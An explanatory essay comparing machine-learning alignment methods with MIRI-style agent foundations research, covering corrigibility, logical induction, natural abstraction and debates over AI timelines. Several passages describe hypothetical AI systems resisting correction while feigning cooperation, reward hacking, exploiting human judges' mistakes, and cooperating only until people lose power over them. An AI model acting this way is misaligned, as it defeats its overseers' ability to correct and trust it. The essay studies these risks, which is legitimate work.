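# Machine-learning alignment techniques or agent foundations: what to work on when powerful AI may come first

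## Two kinds of alignment research and the problem of timing

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations nobody tested. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, in which Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, include everything from government policy to making self-driving cars crash less. They use "alignment" only for the technical task of designing, training, inspecting and testing highly capable systems so that they produce the outcomes their creators want and no others. Restricting a system so that it can do little harm, whatever it pursues, is a separate task that they call AI control.

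Some alignment researchers improve the methods for training, testing and inspecting today's machine-learning systems. Others look for a general theory of how agents reason, decide and hold goals, which may take decades to develop. The case for each kind of work depends partly on how soon very powerful AI will arrive, which nobody knows.

### Why alignment may have to come early

The order of work matters little for most software, because engineers can release a program, see what breaks and repair it. The same goes for present AI systems, whose operators can shut them down and change the code. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda that gave agent foundations its name, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) expected this approach to stop working at some level of capability. A system much smarter than people could acquire its own hardware,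 rewrite its software or create other agents to act for it, and its programmers might then have very little control over it.

Their worry applies even to a system without malice or a human-like desire for power. A system can reach nearly any goal more easily with more resources, and is less likely to reach it if someone replaces that goal with another. A system with a slightly wrong goal therefore has a reason to prevent its own correction and, if it is clever enough, to look cooperative in the meantime. Understanding what its programmers had wanted would not solve the problem, just as people know that sex evolved for reproduction and still use contraceptives.

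Soares and Fallenstein doubted that punishing deception would work, because a capable system would then have an incentive to find forms of manipulation that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They wanted agents that have no incentive to deceive and that reason as though their own design might contain dangerous mistakes. This openness to correction is usually called corrigibility. The shutdown problem is a toy version, in which the task is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without making it want to cause or prevent the press. In 2014 they knew of only a partial solution.

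All of this assumes that advanced systems will have goals in a fairly strong sense, which people in the field dispute. If the assumption holds, alignment has to work before a system becomes too powerful to correct, because after that developers can no longer rely on the usual process of trial and error.

### Direct alignment methods

Direct alignment methods, also called prosaic alignment, are techniques that researchers apply to existing machine-learning systems. In the most familiar, training on human feedback, people rate or compare a system's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the system until its outputs score well. In behavioural testing, researchers put the system through many situations, some designed to elicit bad behaviour, and record what it does. Anthropic's alignment team, in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*,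 describes current measurements of this kind as relatively surface-level. The team thinks they suffice for chatbots, but finds it much less clear what would justify the wide release of a model that could carry out extremely harmful actions and generally avoids them in the laboratory. Interpretability researchers address part of that gap by studying the computation inside a model to find out whether it reached a good answer for a good reason. A modest version is to train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to detect, for example, when it is writing insecure code.

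Scalable oversight deals with tasks that people can no longer judge well. The team at Anthropic compares this to a student taking tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to give answers that earn high marks even when the student knows they are flawed. The reward R that human judges can supply differs from R*, the reward they would give if they made no errors. A model that can predict R − R* can raise its score by exploiting the judges' mistakes, and training on R encourages it to do so. Some remedies use AI assistants trained on R to help people build a better signal R′, and then repeat the step. Another approach accepts the flawed signal and relies on a strong model to generalise past its teacher's errors. Researchers have tried this on a small scale by training GPT-4 under the supervision of the much weaker GPT-2.

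### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals, reasoning and decisions are. Its results are meant to hold for any sufficiently capable system, however it is built. Much of the work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's early programme, called highly reliable agent design, sought complete, principled descriptions of good reasoning and decision-making.

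*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces two characters, one of whom, Alexei, is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. Alexei can hold every possible version of it in his head, and he never has to think about himself. AIXI, a mathematical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is already a good theory of agents like Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ) so that simpler worlds count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it could not exist inside any of the worlds it considers.

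Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis about it. This means she cannot learn in the textbook way, by starting with a complete list of possible worlds and crossing off those that the evidence rules out. She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, she can alter her own workings, and her choice of action is itself a fact about the world. Any real AI system is in Emmy's position, and the remaining classic problems arise from it.

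Decision theory studies what makes an action the best one available. Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If it knows its own program, it may be able to work out that it will take the ten. To compare its options, it must still determine what would happen if it took the five, but the standard formula for conditional probability fails here. The probability of outcome B given action A is P(A and B) / P(A), which is 0/0 for an action the agent is certain not to take.

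Replacing probabilities with proofs makes the problem worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one where x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One statement of this form, S, is "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

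- If a proof of S existed, the agent would find it and take the five.
- The first half of S would then be true. So would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
- A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent can prove this much about itself.
- By Löb's theorem, a result of 1955, whenever a system can prove that a proof of S would make S true, it can prove S outright.

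So the proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes five dollars, which means that more thinking does not correct the error.

Another classic problem is how an agent can trust a successor more capable than itself. Soares and Fallenstein thought it likely that people would build a generally intelligent system which then improved itself or designed something smarter, in which case the outcome would depend on how well the original system judged its successor. If the original system could predict each of the successor's moves, the successor would not be smarter, so it has to judge the successor on general grounds. The natural argument is that the successor reasons much as the original does, the original's reasoning is sound, and so the successor's reasoning is sound too. This argument fails for agents that rely on formal proof, because by Gödel's second incompleteness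 theorem a consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so such an agent cannot vouch even for an equal. Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict minds smarter than one's own.

### A bet on a distant digit of pi

Logical uncertainty, the last of the classic problems, is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. A small bet shows the difficulty.

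Suppose someone offers an agent a ticket that pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and nothing otherwise. The agent has a program that would compute the digit, but the offer expires before the program can finish. Most people would say the agent should pay about ten cents for the ticket. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains that ordinary probability theory does not permit that answer.

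Let φ be the claim that the digit is a 7. By the laws of probability, if A logically implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). If φ is true, it is a truth of arithmetic, so any statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Then P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(φ), and since P(1 + 1 = 2) = 1, P(φ) = 1. If φ is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation gives P(φ) = 0. The ticket is therefore worth either a full dollar or nothing, and a price of ten cents is a mistake in both cases. The agent can learn which value is correct only by computing the digit, which it has no time to do.

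An agent betting on a coin toss can spread its probability over two possible worlds, because both outcomes are consistent with everything it knows. A bet on the 87,653rd digit of pi poses a problem because that digit has the same value in every consistent world.

This puzzle predates AI safety. The statistician Leonard Savage complained that his own theory of personal probability would require anyone betting on a remote digit of pi to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the complaint and judged the problem entirely general.

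Ten cents is the right price for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7, but an agent that has left the ordinary rules of probability needs other rules for setting its prices. If it values ten tickets, one for each possible digit, at twelve cents each, it will pay $1.20 for a set that is certain to return $1. If a partial calculation shows that the digit is odd, the price it puts on the 7 ticket should rise to about twenty cents. A theory of logical uncertainty would determine which prices are reasonable before the computation is done and how they should change as the agent thinks longer.

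Garrabrant and colleagues proposed such a theory. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices for shares in sentences, where each share pays $1 if its sentence is true. Traders may buy and sell at those prices using any strategy that a program can carry out reasonably fast (technically, in polynomial time). The reasoner meets their criterion if no such trader could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They also give an algorithm that meets this criterion.

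Suppose, as a rough example, that a reasoner kept pricing the ticket "this digit of pi is a 7" at fifteen cents for ever more distant digits. A trader could sell it one ticket, wait for the digit to be known, and sell it another, taking in fifteen cents each time and paying out ten on average. The trader's profits would grow without limit, so a reasoner that passes the test cannot price this way forever, and its prices must approach ten cents. This assumes that sevens make up a tenth of pi's digits, which mathematicians believe but have not proved, and that no quick method picks out places where they are more common. For a similar reason, the reasoner's prices for the ten tickets on a single digit must come to add up to a dollar.

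The guarantee holds only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, so it does not strictly determine a probability for the 87,653rd digit in particular. The algorithm also wastes computing power and does not choose which computations to run, so it does little to answer Savage's question of whether the digit is worth computing. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

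This matters for AI because almost all practical reasoning is like this. An agent working out the consequences of a plan, or the effects of running a piece of software, may have every relevant fact and still not know the answer. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know what it would mean for such reasoning to be trustworthy before anyone had to trust the reasoning of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

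### The agendas of 2014 and 2016

MIRI published Soares and Fallenstein's agenda as a technical report in 2014. It has three aims: an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, a way to specify good goals, and an agent that helps its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably make. Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that few others were studying and on which they thought immediate progress was possible. They left out program verification, for instance, because it already had a lively research community. They also wanted topics that concerned alignment in particular and that people could not safely delegate to AI systems.

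Two years later, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley set out a different list in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper covered accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
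|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that makes the cleaning faster |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision, having been set to earn reward for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone like a sweet wrapper, because it can seldom ask whose things are whose |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Carry habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

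For each problem, they suggested experiments that a machine-learning laboratory could start immediately. To study side effects, they proposed a toy world full of vases, laid out differently on every run, to test whether an agent could learn to avoid breaking them without being told to. They thought that discussing extreme scenarios with superintelligent agents was unnecessary for this work and tended to become speculative. They described MIRI's research as more philosophical than their own and not much concerned with modern machine learning.

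The two groups were looking at some of the same problems, however. Both papers mention an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillating circuit instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein took this as a reason to think that testing would never be enough without a formal understanding of why a system behaves well. Amodei and colleagues classed it as reward hacking, observed that work on the subject had been mostly theoretical, and called for experiments that would induce the problem and test solutions.

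### The timing problem

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away, and they argued for starting alignment research early. They also warned that developers might learn how to build generally intelligent systems without acquiring the understanding needed to align them, so that powerful AI would exist long before the tools for using it safely. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ widely. If it comes in a few years, a theory that takes thirty years to develop will be too late to help. Direct methods can be ready sooner, but researchers develop them on systems that people can still correct, and the methods may fail on systems that are beyond human correction.

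Soares and Fallenstein mentioned one possible way around the timing problem: leaving part of the work to early smarter-than-human systems, provided that people could trust the research those systems produced. They did not think this would work for every task. For example, an AI with an incentive to deceive its programmers should not be given the task of removing that incentive.

Three answers to the timing problem have supporters. One is to settle the foundations first, on the view that nobody can safely build very powerful AI without them. Another is to put direct methods first, because they apply to the systems developers are building. The third, the bootstrapping plan, is to use direct methods to align moderately powerful AI, which can do research about as well as good human experts, and then have that AI finish the foundations before anyone builds a superintelligence.

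## The case for settling the foundations first

People who want to settle the foundations first think that developers will get one real attempt at aligning a very powerful system, and will probably fail unless they understand what they are building. The clearest short statement of this view came from a sceptic, Daniel Dewey, who in 2017 led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that had funded MIRI. He and his colleagues spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down the case for highly reliable agent design, MIRI's early programme. The more detailed versions neither persuaded them nor seemed to capture what MIRI believed, so Dewey used a simple one instead.

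### The basic case

Dewey's reconstruction runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people would be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once those systems became capable enough.
2. Developers who have no satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes in designing one.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
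4. Developers therefore need to understand what they are doing before they build such a system, starting with an account of good reasoning and decision-making.

Dewey thought the argument, which doesn't depend on any particular way for AI to go wrong, rested on the value of understanding as a protection against problems nobody has thought of yet. He compared the research to basic science, such as Faraday's and Maxwell's work on electromagnetism or Turing's on computation, which began with dissatisfaction over something unexplained and led to discoveries few people could have predicted. A good theory can also let engineers state guarantees about a system and help them design better tests. Dewey agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system if nobody can describe how it works in a way that gives confidence in its alignment, but he thought MIRI's research was unlikely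 to supply that description.

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, called this a decent summary but rephrased the third step to say that many mistakes look small early in the design process and leave the finished system extremely hard to align. He compared this to a decision made in the early 1970s by the designers of the C programming language, who chose to mark the end of each piece of text with a zero (a "null") instead of storing the text's length at the front. A program has to read such text to the end to find its length. If the programmer forgets to check the length, a copy can run past the space set aside for it and overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Attackers were still exploiting errors of this kind decades later.

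Soares expected any large program to contain trivial flaws, and he did not think AI code had to be bug-free or proven safe to be worth running. He thought the most likely result of a serious design flaw was a system that didn't work, and another likely result was one so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to release it. He therefore expected a careful team to fail in a way it could see. It might be unable to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), or it might see that its system was misaligned and have no idea how to fix it in a reasonable time.

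This makes the case less dramatic but in some ways stronger, because it no longer requires every flaw to stay hidden until disaster. A team stuck at the roadblock would need an understanding of the system's reasoning, which Soares thought would be particularly hard to build late in development. The danger would then come largely from other teams. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher whom MIRI has supported, said in an interview with Will Petillo that developers may catch a problem in time without knowing what to do about it, and that eventually somebody will go ahead anyway.

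Soares gave unforeseen problems less weight than Dewey had. MIRI already expected several kinds of failure. For example, the quantity a system maximises might match what people want while the system is weak but diverge from it as the system grows stronger. MIRI studied logical uncertainty, the problem behind the bet on a digit of pi, because understanding such reasoning should help with many failures at once, rather than assigning one research problem to each danger. Soares cited Bayesian probability as a precedent, since machine-learning researchers use it to justify their methods.

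### What MIRI meant by understanding

In MIRI's 2018 research update, Soares called this aim "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he was confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. At twenty, he was still a lesser mathematician than they were, but he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

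Because concepts can pass from one person to another in this way, a small institute like MIRI could hope to affect AI that other people would build. It would clarify the basic ideas and pass them to the developers who needed them. This is also why MIRI valued logical induction, which no engineer was using. A few years earlier, nobody could write down even an impractical method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims. Soares thought that current ideas of "optimisation", and of "aiming" a system at a task, were similarly confused. Developers might still reach AGI without resolving that confusion, just as evolution produced human intelligence without any theory of how intelligence works.

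The institute kept embedded agency, the study of agents in Emmy's position, as a major focus. It still left the robustness of current systems to others, because it expected an AGI built on similar principles to be too opaque to align. But it added a second line of work, in which researchers built software to test their intuitions. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters little by little to reduce its errors. The alternative could be slower, but it should be just as widely applicable and much easier to understand and align. MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician, but it now believed that good engineers could help too.

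MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, partly because it could not tell which insights would help other people build more capable AI. Soares said a theory of alignment might be like interval arithmetic, which computes an upper and a lower bound for each result instead of a single number. This makes calculations more trustworthy without speeding them up, and if alignment theory is similar, MIRI should publish it widely. Or it might be like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of the methods that can. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely when they did not have to worry about where an idea might lead.

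MIRI expected the policy to make recruiting and fundraising harder and to deprive it of useful criticism. The policy also left outsiders little way to judge the new work, especially since Soares conceded that the case for its value had to rest mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. MIRI has since turned to outreach and policy work. Kosoy told Petillo that it did so because it believes too little time is left to develop the theory.

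### Kosoy's conservative plan

Kosoy still puts theory first. She calls her plan the conservative metastrategy. A metastrategy is a way to find a solution to alignment in time to use it.

1. Stop all other work on AI capabilities, as far as possible.
2. Develop the mathematical theory of agents until it supports proposals for alignment that deserve high confidence, leaving until last any results that would directly help people build stronger AI.
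3. Test the theory in ways that carry very little risk even if the theory is wrong or its assumptions fail in practice.
4. If the tests reveal problems, return to the theory.
5. Otherwise run bolder tests, one step at a time, until it is safe to deploy an AI system that can defend the world against unaligned AI.

She thinks a competent civilisation would obviously do this, because no other route leads to a good long-term outcome without unnecessary risks. She accepts that this doesn't prove it is the best plan for our civilisation. Some people doubt that a mathematical theory of agents is possible. She replies that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt before trying something else.

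Her plan is the reverse of what she calls the incrementalist metastrategy, which she thinks is roughly what the more safety-conscious AI companies profess to follow. Under that strategy, a company advances capabilities by any means that work, looks for a way to align the new system, checks the result with tests and interpretability tools, and then moves on to the next advance. Kosoy told Petillo that this trial and error will probably fix present systems' problems, at least well enough for commercial use. It stops being acceptable when a failure would be a global catastrophe, because no one would be left alive to try again.

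Kosoy's first objection to the incremental approach is that knowledge of a new capability could leak, allowing less careful developers to build on it before anyone has learned to align the first system. Preventing this would take strict secrecy or government control. She doubts that AI companies can keep secrets well enough, since even the safety-conscious ones publish many technical details and their employees may take what they know to other firms.

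She admits that theoretical discoveries can leak too, and that some would help people build dangerous AI. But she argues that many would not, and that someone would still have to turn the others into working systems. The risks would also be easier to foresee if dangerous advances came only from a solid theory. Incremental developers, by contrast, work directly on the systems she considers most dangerous, which are opaque, found by trial and error, and selected only for what they can do. She compares this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

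This answer is a reasonable response to the risk of leaks from the theorists themselves. It is a weaker defense of the whole plan, because the first step asks nearly everyone else to stop until the theory is finished. Governments strong enough to enforce that could probably also keep an incremental developer's discoveries from careless rivals. Kosoy says the main way her plan could fail is if nobody manages to stop other research. She also says the theory has a long way to go, though she told Petillo that she expects multiple decades to pass before AI poses an existential risk. Her plan therefore depends heavily on either long timelines or a very effective halt.

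Her second objection is that developers cannot measure alignment. In practice, she says, companies treat a system as aligned if it follows their intentions closely enough to be a profitable product. A system could meet this standard for years and then suddenly fail it, even if its capabilities grew smoothly. For example, AI agents might cooperate because people have power over them. If people gradually hand the economy over to these agents, at some point people will no longer have that power, and the agents will lose their reason to cooperate.

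Behavioural tests would be enough only if developers could also rule out a system that looks aligned in every situation they try but reasons quite differently from how they suppose. Kosoy therefore wants interpretability tools that could detect any unintended motive, and she wants them before the first round of the incremental process ends. Even if someone built such a tool, it would be hard to know that it worked without a theory or an independent way of measuring alignment. She claimed that companies have no tools at all for finding out how language models reason. That was too strong, since simple classifiers can already detect some things from a model's internal activity, but they fall far short of the tools she wants.

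Kosoy's own plan has a similar difficulty, because an experiment small enough to be safe if the theory is wrong may also be too small to expose the error. She would answer that a theory at least gives people grounds for extending results to untested conditions. Without one, she told Petillo, a researcher can follow a trend line and miss a sudden change in behaviour a few steps ahead. She contrasts AI with climate change, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. If scientists had only a correlation between carbon dioxide and warming, they could argue about it forever. She doesn't insist on complete proofs. Cryptographers rely on unproven conjectures with strong evidence behind them, and she thinks alignment researchers might have to do the same.

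The third objection is that capabilities may advance in unpredictable jumps. A new kind of system could make earlier alignment techniques useless, and a careful developer could then be unable to proceed safely for a dangerously long time while its discovery leaked out. A jump could also open a gap between the most capable AI and the most capable AI that anyone knows how to align. A gap large enough to give the unaligned system a decisive advantage would be catastrophic. A smaller gap would still be dangerous if less careful developers learned of the advance, because they might then join a race they could never have led on their own.

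This depends on the forecast that the jumps will come. Kosoy believes they will, but she noted when she wrote that companies had claimed to follow the incremental plan for only a few years and had produced few large surprises in that time. Jumps would also hurt her own plan by leaving less time for theory. However, a general theory of agents would be more likely to still apply after a change of design than a technique made for one type of network.

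### Wentworth's plan and the shared bottleneck

In *The Plan*, John Wentworth (2021) proposed to clear up the fundamental confusions about agency and then build an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them. He guessed that AGI was ten to fifteen years away and gave himself a better than even chance of succeeding in time.

Wentworth thinks nobody understands agents as well as an engineer putting a satellite into orbit understands that task. The engineer knows what the main subproblems are, which approximations work and what is safe to ignore. In Wentworth's view, researchers can't yet say whether an *E. coli* bacterium is an agent, whether it has a goal, or how to tell if one agent is trying to help another. Until they can answer such questions, he argues, they can't tell whether a change to an AI system has brought them closer to alignment. He compares their efforts to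 trying to reach the Moon by making gliders fly further.

Wentworth attributed MIRI's slow progress to its choice of questions. MIRI had mostly asked how to design an AI with desirable properties, whereas he wanted to know what agents in general are like. For example, to study whether an agent could copy itself faithfully, MIRI used formal proof systems that prove things about their successors. Wentworth saw the same problem as the starting point for a model of evolution. A researcher could begin with things that copy themselves perfectly, introduce small copying errors, and compare the results with how organisms evolve. A general theory of agents could draw evidence from biology, economics and machine learning.

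The 2023 version of *The Plan* gives interpretability a larger role. Researchers would first understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. They would then look among those concepts for a good alignment target and change the system to pursue it, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search. This step assumes that advanced systems contain a general search process that researchers can point at a new goal.

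Wentworth doesn't expect events to follow this plan exactly. He looks for problems that block many different plans, because such a problem probably also blocks plans he hasn't thought of. For example, someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not have known which design would work, but almost any approach would have required quick prototypes and some way of seeing the fields and charges inside a material.

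The bottleneck he chose is natural abstraction, the question of which features of the world very different minds will all represent as concepts. For example, the molecules of a gas in a box collide chaotically, so any uncertainty about their initial state grows exponentially. After a short time, almost the only facts that help predict the gas are its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A superintelligence would have to summarise the gas much as a physicist does, because the other information is no longer available to it.

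He gives several examples of work that gets stuck without a theory of abstraction:

- Interpretability researchers have to decide which parts of a network stand for concepts. They might choose single neurons, or directions in the network's activity, but these often respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth takes this as a sign that people have picked convenient units instead of discovering the natural ones.
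- A theory of agents that copy themselves has to say what makes one thing a copy of another when the two differ in some of their atoms.
- A person who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing that it is. An AI that serves this wish must connect an idea in the person's head with an object in the garden.

Kosoy's plan offers most of its benefit once the theory is well advanced, but Wentworth expects partial progress to help right away by improving interpretability and showing engineers which failures to look for. He would therefore keep working on foundations until AGI seemed only 18 to 24 months away, and then build something from the best understanding available. He does not reject experiments. An engineer in 1600 who wanted to build a mile-high tower would have done better to test beams and materials than to build a series of slightly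 taller towers.

The bottleneck argument is weaker for plans that don't require translating between an AI's concepts and human ones, although Wentworth thinks the usual candidates will fail for other reasons. The argument also assumes that the concepts needed to state human values are natural ones. Some readers of Wentworth's December 2025 update disputed this, arguing that ideas such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built. Others doubted that a small edit could retarget a mind. One asked what change to a person's brain would make them spend fifty years alone on an island working on a single problem in number theory, without ever wondering why. Another pointed out that people can make quite good plans for goals they don't hold, which suggests that planning ability is separable from the goal, at least for a short time.

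In 2021 Wentworth expected to have a workable paradigm for the field within about five years. By the end of 2025 he and his collaborator David Lorell had what they considered one firm foothold, a mathematical account of "natural latents". Roughly, a natural latent is information that an observer can recover from any of several parts of a system and that explains everything the parts have in common. The five years were nearly over, and they were still looking for the next foothold and did not know what it would be.

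### Would small mistakes be catastrophic?

The third step of Dewey's reconstruction, that even minor design mistakes are likely to be catastrophic, is the hardest to defend. Soares's amendments weaken it, since he expected most serious flaws to produce a system that doesn't work or is visibly misaligned. His example from C supports only part of the claim. The design decision was very damaging and hard to undo, but programmers patched the resulting flaws one at a time and civilisation survived them.

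Dewey also objected that if poor understanding leaves developers open to many unknown problems, some will probably appear early, in systems too weak to do enormous harm, and attentive researchers can then go back to the theory. He drew on an argument by the researcher Paul Christiano that an AI doesn't need a perfect grasp of human wishes. An AI whose grasp is roughly right will know that people want it to ask before acting and not to manipulate them, so they can correct the remaining errors. Kosoy, by contrast, told Petillo that enough trial and error will eventually produce capable agents from almost any starting point, but that no similar process draws agents towards human values.

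Wentworth offers a distinction that helps here. Suppose that *U* measures how good an outcome really is, and that *V* is the goal developers have given the system. Suppose also that *V* is never wrong by more than a small amount ε. If *x* is the best outcome according to *V*, and *y* is the best according to *U*, then

U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

However powerful the system is, it chooses an outcome at most 2ε worse than the best possible one, so a mistake that is small everywhere does little harm.

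The dangerous mistakes are small in familiar conditions and large in others. Wentworth's example is a Soviet nail factory. When planners judged it by the number of nails it made, it produced huge numbers of useless tacks, and when they switched to weight, it made big useless lumps of metal. Both measures had worked well enough while the factory was making ordinary nails, but failed once it optimised for them. A powerful AI would search far more widely than a factory manager, so it would be more likely to find conditions in which pursuing its goal doesn't give its designers what they want.

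This reply makes the premise more believable by narrowing it to mistakes that ordinary testing would miss, but it doesn't establish how common those mistakes are. If AI improves gradually, developers will have more chances to find them, although a system that depends on people has a reason to behave well until it no longer depends on them. Dewey accepted that some failures of this sort would not appear in earlier systems, but thought that at least some of the informative ones probably would. Kosoy doesn't claim to have settled the question. She hopes that the theory will eventually produce much stronger arguments that AI is dangerous, or else show that there is no need to worry.

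## The case for working on machine-learning techniques first

People who prioritize machine-learning techniques expect the first very powerful AI systems to resemble today's. If they are right, research on current systems is the most likely to apply to those powerful ones. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument in November 2016.

### Prosaic AI

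Christiano uses the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can replicate human behaviour even though its builders learned nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. They would build it using existing learning methods with much more data and computing power. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, which he thought was enough to make prosaic AGI the largest focus of alignment research.

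He expected developers to train such a system by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. His example was an automated company that maximises profit. If the learning methods were powerful enough, it might beat human firms at making widgets, influencing governments and extorting rivals. The shareholders would benefit only as long as they controlled its hardware and its score. Nobody knew how to make it pursue what the shareholders wanted instead of a number that is easy to calculate. Developers could agree to hold such systems back, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few defectors might overtake everyone else.

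Christiano thought researchers could start on this problem immediately, because the alignment proposals he knew of depended only weakly on details such as a network's architecture. Even if those details turned out to be crucial, waiting to learn them would have a limited benefit. If the most likely design has probability *p*, a researcher who bets on it now has a chance *p* of doing relevant work. Knowing the design in advance could therefore make the work at most 1/*p* times as efficient, or four times if *p* is a quarter.

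His argument about timing matters most here. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later, when many more people will have worked on the problem. With that weighting, someone who gives early arrival only a 20% chance should still care more about the early case (0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8). AI that arrives early is also more likely to be built from existing methods, so work on those methods is most likely to apply in the cases where extra work is most valuable.

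All of this assumes that people can make progress on aligning opaque, learned systems, which many at MIRI doubted. Christiano gave his approach roughly even odds of working, and he understood MIRI's view to be "obviously not". He replied that showing a problem can't be solved is very hard, because the argument has to cover every solution anyone might think of. If aligning prosaic AGI were impossible, he wanted strong evidence early. Developers would then know that they couldn't catch up on alignment after building AGI, and they might take coordination or a different approach to AI more seriously. This is a good reason to try, but it doesn't make success more likely.

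A technique may also fail to carry over even if future systems resemble present ones. In 2016, MIRI began a machine-learning agenda alongside its older one. In it, Taylor and colleagues (2016) required solutions to apply to systems much more capable than any that existed. They considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system never discovering a certain fact or never thinking of a certain strategy.

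Christiano's forecast of how developers would build AI has held up well so far. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that even in 2022 it was quite uncertain how the technology would develop. Since then, developers have kept improving pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text, and have added far more reinforcement learning on top.

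### Dewey's estimates

Daniel Dewey compared the two kinds of research in 2017 and attached numbers to his conclusions. He asked whether highly reliable agent design, if it matured, would significantly help people build aligned AI around the time advanced AI became possible.

He thought there was about a 25% chance that the theory would apply at all. He knew of no one who had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. He thought the theory was even less likely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because that AI would probably look like existing machine learning. Much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look different.

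Dewey also noticed that few AI researchers strongly supported the programme. Taking both points together, he put the chance that the mature theory would significantly help at about 20%, assuming that people did relatively little other alignment research. But he was about 75% confident that other research was more promising, especially an approach he called learning to reason from humans. If that approach worked, the theory would add little, so he lowered his estimate to about 10% and treated that as the figure to use for decisions.

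He didn't reach this estimate by multiplying probabilities. If the theory could help only in the remaining 25% of cases, and the questions were independent, the answer would be 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. His respect for MIRI's researchers helped keep his estimate up. He thought it would be wrong to put as little as 1% on their views being closer to the truth than his.

These are Dewey's personal credences from 2017. He put question marks after the 25% and the 75%, and he thought it very likely that parts of his assessment were mistaken.

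Learning to reason from humans would mean training an AI on the steps of its reasoning, so that each step matched what people do or won their approval. The AI could then reach a very harmful decision only through a chain of steps that people endorsed. It could also learn to be cautious, for example by checking with people in unfamiliar situations. Dewey didn't think this was many orders of magnitude harder than what AI systems could already learn. He admitted that very few people had worked on it, and that learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to keep aligned in a system far more powerful than a person.

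Some readers of his assessment thought the comparison was unfair to MIRI. Christiano's version of the approach had received much less criticism than MIRI's work, so it might look better only because fewer people had looked for its faults. Christiano answered that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were concrete enough to write as code. He also expected many of the problems with his approach to come up in MIRI's programme eventually, since idealised methods of induction have reliability problems much like those of machine learning.

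### The reviews of MIRI's papers

Dewey relied partly on a review that his employer had organised the year before. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student took part. MIRI submitted five papers or results that it considered particularly noteworthy, four on logical uncertainty and one on programs that reason about their own proofs. Only Dewey and Christiano, one of the advisers, assessed the result on logical induction, because it was still confidential and not yet written up.

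Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. In one summary of the advisers' discussion, it said that a bright graduate student without a supervisor might have produced as much in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

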